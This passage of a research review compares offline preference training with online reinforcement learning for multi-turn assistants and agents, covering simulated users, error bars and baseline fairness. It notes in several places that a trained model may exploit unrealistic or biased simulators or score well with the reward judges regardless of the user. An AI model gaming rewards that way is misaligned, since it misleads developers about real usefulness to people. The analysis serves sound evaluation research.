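Using a larger, newer 32B model to play the personas made little difference, with a win rate of 63.3%, within the margin of error of the original. With fine-tuned simulated users, the win rate rose from 67.9% for a 7B model to 75.0% for a 32B one. A more capable language model apparently makes a more realistic user only if it has been fine-tuned on data from people.

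Some measures of the simulator's realism, including how long its messages were and when it ended the conversation, tracked the quality of the trained assistants fairly well, but others, such as average word length, did not. The role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, the same fault the patient simulator had in the four-question example.

### What simulated scores predicted

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator. The table shows the judges' scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, with a row for each test user and a column for each assistant, labeled by what it trained on. The last test user is a model fine-tuned on other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants, and none of the assistants in the table trained with it.

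| Test user | Untrained | Plain role-player | Role-player, real openings | Role-player, personas | Fine-tuned user | Logged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Role-player, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
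| Unseen fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

When the plain role-player is the test user, the assistant trained with it scores 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scores 88.7. When the fine-tuned user is the test user, the scores are 72.9 and 82.5. People also clearly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Most earlier studies trained and tested with the same kind of role-player, so they could easily have missed a gap like this.

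An assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind at later turns when it was tested with the fine-tuned user, but the gap stayed about the same across turns when it was tested with a role-player.

The fine-tuned user's scores did not reliably predict human opinion either. In tests with that user, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12.0 points above the untrained model, but people did not notice an improvement. Suh and colleagues blame the unrealistic simulator for the poor result with people. But the judges that supplied the training reward also scored these tests, so the assistant may have learned to score well with them regardless of the user. The human study also covered only writing, whereas the simulated conversations covered all sorts of requests.

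CollabLLM is some evidence that role-playing simulators can work. Its simulator used much the same instructions, yet people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one. However, its assistant was larger, its simulator had access to the target document, and its reward measured closeness to that document as well as interactivity and length. Any of these differences could explain why CollabLLM found a benefit and the other study didn't.

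### Real logs against a live simulator

The last column of the table comes closest to comparing offline and online training under a change of user. The assistant in that column was trained without a simulator. It wrote replies to the histories in real WildChat conversations, and the judges scored each reply by itself. Training used GRPO on newly written replies, so this was not offline DPO. But it shares a central weakness of offline training, because the training never includes a user's response to what the model wrote.

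On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench suits this assistant because, like its training, the test consists of single replies to stored histories.

In the simulated conversations, which don't have that bias, the result depends on the test user. The assistant trained on logs did about as well as the one trained on personas, or slightly worse, with the role-players, and 4.1 points better with the unseen fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat it with all five test users, by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

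Training on logged conversations with real users can therefore prepare a model for realistic users better than training online with an unrealistic simulated user. The best results came from using the same logs to build a simulator and then training online with it. This doesn't isolate the effect of live replies, because the online runs scored whole conversations and the logged run scored single messages. But it suggests that a developer with human logs could use them to build a simulator as well as to make preference pairs.

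A fine-tuned simulator has learned how people replied to older assistants. As the new model changes, their conversations move into situations that the logs don't cover. The simulator's replies may then become unrealistic, and the model can exploit them. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. Errors would have less time to build up, but the model might never be rewarded for asking a question that helps only much later.

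### Agents and users they have not met

Simulated users can also make a task look much easier or harder than it is with real users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, used as the agent throughout, completed 63.6% of τ-bench interactions with real users. When three leading commercial models played the user, its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4%. With two small open models that were not trained to simulate users, it was about 48%. Simulators built for the purpose came within 10.3 percentage points of the success rate with real users.

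These shifts are large compared with the differences between training methods. Agentic-DPO and GRPO scored 1.4 points apart on τ-bench retail with a 9B model, while changing the user moved GPT-5.5's score by about 20 points. The two methods would remain tied if the change affected both equally, but not if real users lowered one method's score much more than the other's.

*MIMESIS* trains a 9B user simulator on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they sent each message. The simulator is also trained on 13 awkward behaviors, such as hiding a requirement or refusing to clarify a request. Phan and colleagues then used it to train agents in the task setting of UserRL, a 2025 framework for reinforcement learning with simulated users. UserRL studies the choice of simulator, along with how to assign and total rewards.

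Two agents trained with GRPO, one with GPT-5.5 as the user, following UserRL's approach, and the other with MIMESIS. A third added coaching, in which another model read the simulator's private thoughts and wrote notes on how each reply could have been better. Training gave more weight to the words to which the agent assigned a higher probability after seeing the notes. The table gives the first agent's average score over eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained on. The other two columns give the points gained by training with MIMESIS instead, and the further points gained by adding coaching.

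| Test user | Score after GRPO with GPT-5.5 | Gain from MIMESIS | Further gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | +3.6 | +0.5 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
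| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| Average | 26.1 | +3.4 | +1.6 |

Training with MIMESIS instead of GPT-5.5 raised scores with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The gain was 4.3 points even with GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5. The coaching, which only the simulator could provide, added another 1.6 points on average, so the skills it taught also worked with other users.

The nine wins are not independent, though, because every row tests the same trained agents. A lucky training run would have raised all nine scores. All nine users are also language models, and the role-play training of Suh and colleagues failed when it moved from simulated users to real ones.

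In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) also train on more than the simulated user's words. The simulator privately labels each of its reactions, for example as confirming a proposal or challenging it, and the agent's preceding actions get credit or blame based on the label. With an 8B model, this method reached an average success rate of 40.6% on nine τ-bench domains, compared with 34.7% for GRPO trained on the final result alone. It also did better on Pare-Bench, a set of 143 phone-app tasks, where the 8B agent solved 15 instead of 9. But Pare-Bench changes the task and the way the user and agent interact, so the result is better evidence about new tasks than about new users. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the agent could exploit a biased simulator through these labels.

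### Crossing the method with the user

None of these studies varies both the training method and the user, so none can show which method works best with a new user. The smallest experiment that could would train one starting model with offline multi-turn DPO, online DPO and GRPO, each against two simulated users, such as a plain role-player and a fine-tuned simulator, producing six assistants. Each assistant would then talk to both simulators, a third simulator not used in training, and people.

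The number of conversations, the opening requests and the reward should be the same throughout. For offline DPO, the starting model would hold all its conversations with the training user before any updates, so offline and online DPO would differ only in whether new conversations are collected as the model is updated. The final test should use different judges from those that supplied the reward.

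Let $S_m(u, v)$ be the score of method $m$ after training with user $u$ and testing with user $v$. The average benefit of having trained with the test user is

$$D_m = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[S_m(A,A) - S_m(B,A)\big] + \big[S_m(B,B) - S_m(A,B)\big]\Big)$$

Each difference compares two assistants with the same test user, because some simulators lead to higher scores for every assistant. Suh and colleagues' results already give the value for GRPO. With the plain role-player as $A$ and the fine-tuned user as $B$, it is half the sum of (88.5 − 88.7) and (82.5 − 72.9), or 4.7 points. Nearly all of it comes from moving from a role-player in training to a more realistic user in testing.

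A lower value for offline DPO would mean that it depends less on the user it was trained with. The scores themselves also matter, because a method that taught the model nothing would have a value of zero. The three positions predict different results.

| Position | With the training user | With a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Offline preference training is enough | Offline DPO is close behind the online methods | Offline DPO loses least and catches up |
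| Online reinforcement learning is needed | GRPO leads | GRPO keeps its lead, because it has practised recovering from mistakes |
| Fresh conversations matter most | Online DPO and GRPO are level, and both beat offline DPO | The order stays the same |

The user an assistant trains with could also turn out to matter more than the training method. All three assistants trained with the fine-tuned user would then rank ahead of all three trained with the role-player. Existing results make this quite plausible. Changing only the simulator produced a 57.3% win rate with people, and training on logged conversations with real users prepared assistants better for an unseen realistic user than online training with a role-player did.

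A well-equipped laboratory could run this experiment. One GRPO run in the study by Suh and colleagues took about 600 GPU-hours and 100,000 simulated conversations. If no run took more GPU-hours than that, three runs for each of the six assistants would take at most about 10,800, roughly what their whole study used. The human test would compare the three methods with one another under each training user, which makes six pairs. With about 94 people per pair at $10 each, as in their study, the test would need about 570 people and cost about $5,700. Each win rate would still be uncertain by about 4 points, so the test could miss a modest difference between the methods.

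## How the choice and tuning of baselines affect the ranking

Researchers often give competing methods different starting models, data or numbers of attempts. Several of these differences are large enough to explain one method's published lead over another. Many favour a paper's own method, but a few make offline DPO look better than it is. Small test sets and single training runs add random variation, which the published error bars often understate.

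### Error bars and luck

On AppWorld, DMPO scored 59.0 ± 1.2 and LOOP scored 71.3 ± 1.3. Chen and colleagues calculated each error bar from five evaluations of one trained model. The error bars therefore measure how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with other tasks or another training run.

The standard error from the choice of tasks depends on the success rate $p$ and the number of tasks $n$:

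$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The binomial standard error for a 59% success rate on the 168 normal tasks is $\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.41 / 168}$, or about 3.8 points, three times DMPO's published error bar.

The standard error may be even higher than 3.8 points, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. The 168 tasks are 56 scenarios with three versions of each, and an agent that fails one version often fails the others. If the outcomes were independent, DMPO would solve all three versions of a scenario about 21% of the time ($0.59^3$), but it did so 36.6% of the time. If the three versions always succeeded or failed together, the test would have the statistical power of only 56 tasks, and the standard error would be 6.6 points. Averaging five evaluations reduces only the noise from the agent's own randomness.

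LOOP's lead of 12.3 points over DMPO amounts to about 21 tasks. By the same formula, the standard error of the difference is between 5.2 and 8.9 points, so the lead is 1.4 to 2.4 standard errors. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this range suggests, because both agents attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. LOOP is probably better, but the order of the methods just below it is very weak evidence of which of them is better, because DMPO, expert iteration and both versions of GRPO are within one point of each other, which is less than two tasks.

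The main AppWorld table also reports only the best training run of each method. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. LOOP's standard deviation was 4.8 points, so choosing its best run should add about 4.1 points, close to the 4.9 it actually added. If Chen and colleagues trained DMPO only once, it is fairer to compare its score with LOOP's average, which is 7.4 points higher. If DMPO's score was also the best of three runs, and its standard deviation was similar to the 2.8 points for GRPO without the drift penalty, DMPO's average would be about 56.6%, nearly 10 points below LOOP's.

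The choice of the best run is noisy because it depended on a validation set with only 57 usable tasks, where a score of 60% has a standard error of 6.5 points. For GRPO without the drift penalty, the chosen run scored 59.0% on the normal test, slightly below the 60.2% average of all three runs.

Chen and colleagues write that LOOP "significantly outperforms other methods". Its average is 6.2 points higher than that of GRPO without the drift penalty, with a standard error of 3.2 points on the difference. With only three runs per method, this lead of 1.9 standard errors is suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual test.

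Noise is a bigger problem in the mathematics test that Wu and colleagues used for CollabLLM, where online DPO solved 33 of the 200 problems and offline DPO solved 31. That 1.0-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Comparing the two models problem by problem would not make it significant. In the most favourable case, online DPO solved the same 31 problems and two more. If either model was equally likely to be the one that solved each extra problem, the same model would solve both half the time.

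If the models were tested on separate samples of problems, each would need to attempt about 10,800 for a 1-point difference to reach two standard errors. The 200-problem test is too small even to establish that online DPO improved on the untrained model, which solved 22 problems. On the larger, 600-problem coding test, PPO's 1.7-point lead over offline DPO is less than one standard error.

### Extra training

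CollabLLM's online DPO model started from the finished offline DPO model, so the comparison between them favours online DPO. The offline stage made eight passes through its data in batches of 64, and the online stage added one pass in batches of 32. If both stages had the same number of examples per pass, the online model received 25% more updates than the offline model.

The extra training could account for all of online DPO's lead in task success, which is at most 1.0 point, and for some of its larger lead in interactivity. Training the offline model on stored pairs for 25% more updates would show how much of each lead comes from the extra training. The offline model had already made eight passes through its data, so it may have had little left to learn from those pairs, and more offline training might not have closed the gap.

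PPO started from the supervised model and online DPO from the offline DPO model, so their final scores don't show which method improved its starting model more. On documents, PPO gained 3.3 BLEU points over its starting model, while online DPO gained 0.4. On coding, the gains were 2.3 and 0.7 points. On mathematics, PPO lost 0.5 points and online DPO gained 1.0. PPO also made five passes to online DPO's one, so its larger gains on documents and coding could come from more training.

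Sometimes the DPO baseline gets the extra training. In the SOTOPIA comparison, only the DPO runs began with imitation training. If that stage helped, GRPO's advantage over online DPO is larger than the measured lead.

### Conversations from other models

In the dialogue-game study by Horst and colleagues, only GRPO learned from the model's own games, which probably favours it on unseen games.

Two other studies give a rough estimate of the effect's size, though they measure different things. Switching to the model's own replies or attempts raised DPO's score by 5.9 points in the REFUEL experiments and the 14B model's score by 8.0 points in *DeLoop*. An effect of 6 to 8 points would be about half or more of GRPO's 12.3-point lead over dialogue-level DPO on unseen games, and would match or exceed the lead of about 6 points that remains without Matchit.

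The archive of other models' games may have helped DPO on familiar games because it probably includes winning strategies that Llama would rarely find by itself.

The methods also trained on different mixes of games. Taboo made up 46% of the dialogue-level DPO pairs but 13% of GRPO's games. A game in which one player has to identify an item from the other's description made up 17% of the DPO pairs and 37% of GRPO's games. Changing the source of the games without matching this mix would therefore not isolate the effect of on-policy data.

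The turn-level DPO pairs also treat every message in a successful game as a good one, a flaw that Horst and colleagues acknowledge. In their example from Taboo, the first clue for "ugly" leads the other player to guess "eyesore", and only the second clue works. Turn-level training would mark both clues as good. This puts turn-level DPO at a disadvantage, but the study did not test a version with better labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

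### Fresh data under an offline label

In the AppWorld comparison with LOOP, DMPO trained on fresh attempts, so the comparison is not one between offline and online training. Chen and colleagues list DMPO under DPO in their results table, which could suggest that it trained offline, but they later count it among the "reinforcement-learning-like methods".

Treating DMPO's 59.0% as an offline result overstates how well offline training works. Chen and colleagues did not run DMPO on stored attempts, but two comparisons suggest how much lower it might have scored. On AppWorld, expert iteration, which uses fresh data, scored 10.4 points higher than rejection fine-tuning, which uses stored data. On single-turn mathematics, DPO scored 5.0 points higher with fresh data than with stored data. A similar loss would put offline DMPO at about 49% to 54%.

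DPO with tree search used stored pairs and scored only 2.0 points below DMPO, which is evidence of a smaller drop in score from using old data. But tree search can find better actions than ordinary attempts do, which could hide part of that drop.

### Six attempts or two

LOOP's six attempts per task gave it an advantage over DMPO, which made two, because more attempts are more likely to include both a success and a failure. If the agent solves a task 40% of the time, two attempts include both outcomes 48% of the time, and six attempts include both 95% of the time. For a task it solves 10% of the time, the figures are 18% and 47%.

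AppWorld's partial credit reduces the problem because DMPO can learn from some pairs where both attempts fail, but it still doesn't use pairs with nearly equal rewards.

The effect of extra attempts could be as large as LOOP's lead, judging by the 16.4 points that CANOPY lost with smaller groups. But extra attempts alone don't guarantee a better result, since GRPO also made six attempts and did no better than DMPO on the normal test.

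A fairer DMPO run would also make six attempts per task. It could pair each success with each failure, for up to nine pairs if three attempts succeed and three fail, or it could train on a single pair made of the best and worst attempts. Either design would help separate the benefit of seeing more attempts from the benefit of LOOP's loss.

Expert iteration is a better-matched baseline for LOOP on this point. Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tasks and attempts per iteration and matched as many of the other settings as they could, but expert iteration learns only from full successes. LOOP's best run scored 13.0 points higher than expert iteration's, which is good evidence that learning from failures and partial successes helps. The comparison doesn't show whether a policy gradient uses those attempts better than a DPO loss would.

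### A solution that only one method sees

On ColBench's programming tasks, SWEET-RL's success rate was 6.0 points higher than multi-turn DPO's. Only SWEET-RL's critic had access to the reference solution, and when Zhou and colleagues removed it, SWEET-RL's success rate fell by 9.2 points, more than its entire lead.

With 1,000 test tasks, SWEET-RL's 9.2-point fall without the solution is more than four standard errors, so the solution almost certainly mattered. Without it, SWEET-RL clearly loses its advantage over multi-turn DPO, but DPO's 3.2-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors, so DPO may not be better.

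Access to the reference solution isn't enough to make a language model a good judge, however. In another test, Zhou and colleagues had the untrained 8B model write several candidate messages at each turn and used different judges to choose the best one. One judge was an ordinary language model that had access to the reference solution. Its choices helped a little, but much less than the trained critic's. The researchers found that length and formatting easily distracted it from whether a message would help solve the task.

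SWEET-RL also trained on new candidate messages from the current policy, which gave it fresher data than multi-turn DPO. The version of SWEET-RL without the solution also used such candidates but scored no higher than DPO, so the fresher data alone can't explain SWEET-RL's lead.

A DPO baseline could receive the same information if a language model with access to the solution ranked new messages at each turn and DPO trained on those pairs. The judge chose poorly in the other test, which suggests that this baseline would not match SWEET-RL, but comparing the two would show how much the trained critic adds.

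### The same settings are not always fair

Chen and colleagues gave their under-tuned PPO critic the same basic settings as LOOP, which favours LOOP if those settings suit LOOP better.

They also chose the least resource-intensive of four possible critic designs, a small three-layer network that reads the policy's internal state. They kept the critic's training loss from updating the policy's weights because letting it do so made training unstable. A separate language model would have taken more memory but could have learned its own representation of the task.

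The mean squared error of the critic's predictions mostly stayed above 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. On a task with ten unit tests, an error of 0.1 equals one test. Some of this error comes from chance in the agent's later actions, which no critic could predict, so the total error doesn't measure how much a better critic would help.

It is hard to estimate how much better PPO might have done on AppWorld with better tuning. Its best run scored 7.2 points below GRPO's and 20.5 below LOOP's. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld results, changing the model size shifted PPO's score relative to GRPO's by more than 20 points. Better tuning could plausibly close the gap with GRPO on AppWorld, but is less likely to close the gap with LOOP.

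A shared learning rate may also have hurt DMPO. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in all their experiments, ten times the rate that Wu and colleagues used for DPO. Both studies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The models and batch sizes differed, so the lower rate isn't necessarily right for AppWorld.

A preference method can fail entirely at the wrong learning rate. This may have happened to ETO's single-action version, which collapsed at the usual rate. There is no sign that DMPO failed that badly on AppWorld, since it improved on the untrained model by nearly 20 points. But a short search over learning rates for DMPO would make LOOP's lead over it much easier to interpret.

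### Single-turn studies with closer controls

In 2024, three studies compared the methods more carefully on single answers. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started both methods from the same supervised models and looked for the settings PPO needs. Normalising the advantages, using large batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one helped PPO most. PPO then beat DPO on dialogue and programming tasks. DPO did worse when the answers in its training data differed from the model's own, and reducing that difference helped.

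*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss and found that online training did better when models had drifted equally far from their starting point. Training offline on a shuffled copy of the answers from an online run did not close the gap, so the range of answers in the data can't fully explain it. Offline training made models better at telling good answers from bad ones, while online training made them better at writing good answers.

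In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separately measured the effects of several training choices, including the algorithm and the preference data. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, so if a study trains two methods on different data, the difference in data can easily hide the effect of the algorithm.

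Some of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to PPO may have come from fresh data, since online DPO matched GRPO in the 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Their semi-online runs did as well on mathematics, so closing the gap that Tang and colleagues measured may not require fully online training.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) again compared online and offline training with the same DPO loss, this time on summarization. Online training did better on ordinary summaries but not on two-word ones. They argue that online training helps most when learning to judge an answer is easier than learning to write one. This is probably true of many multi-turn tasks. For example, a unit test can check a program that took a long conversation to specify.

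All of these results come from single-turn answers, so they don't show how much a simulated user or assigning credit to individual turns would change the ranking. For agents, the details of online training can matter far more than the choice between PPO and DPO did in 2024. CANOPY lost 17.4 points from a second update on each batch, about seven times the largest difference that Ivison and colleagues found.

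### Which conditions matched

The table covers the main multi-turn comparisons and one single-turn study. "Partly" means the conditions matched in some respects but not others, and "Unclear" means it is uncertain whether they matched.

| Comparison | Starting checkpoint | Data | Reward | Budget | Tuning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP and DMPO, AppWorld | Yes | Partly: both used fresh attempts, but in different numbers | Partly: DMPO used only which attempt was better | No: six attempts per task against two | Unclear: same learning rate, which may not suit both |
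| LOOP and PPO with a critic, AppWorld | Yes | Yes: fresh attempts | Yes | Unclear: PPO also had to train a critic | No: the critic needed more tuning |
| Online and offline DPO, CollabLLM | No: online continued from offline | No: Llama's responses against GPT-4o's | Yes | No: online had an extra stage | Unclear |
| PPO and offline DPO, CollabLLM | No: PPO started from the supervised model | No: Llama's responses against GPT-4o's | Yes | No: different stages and numbers of passes | Unclear |
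| SWEET-RL and multi-turn DPO, ColBench | Yes | Partly: same stored conversations, but SWEET-RL added new messages | Partly: same final reward, but only SWEET-RL's critic saw the solution | No: SWEET-RL also trained a critic | Partly: both tested at several settings |
| GRPO and dialogue-level DPO, dialogue games | Yes, for the runs from the supervised checkpoint | No: its own games against other models' | No: game scores against success or failure | No: different numbers of games | Unclear |
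| REFUEL and any-turn REBEL with logged histories | Yes | No: the histories differed by design, but so did their lengths | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| GRPO and offline DPO, tutoring | Yes: same base model | No: new conversations against stored pairs | No: only GRPO's main reward included the student's success | Unclear | Unclear |
| Online and offline DPO, single-turn mathematics | Yes | No: the source differed by design | Yes | No: online generated more distinct answers | Partly: only online updated its reference policy |
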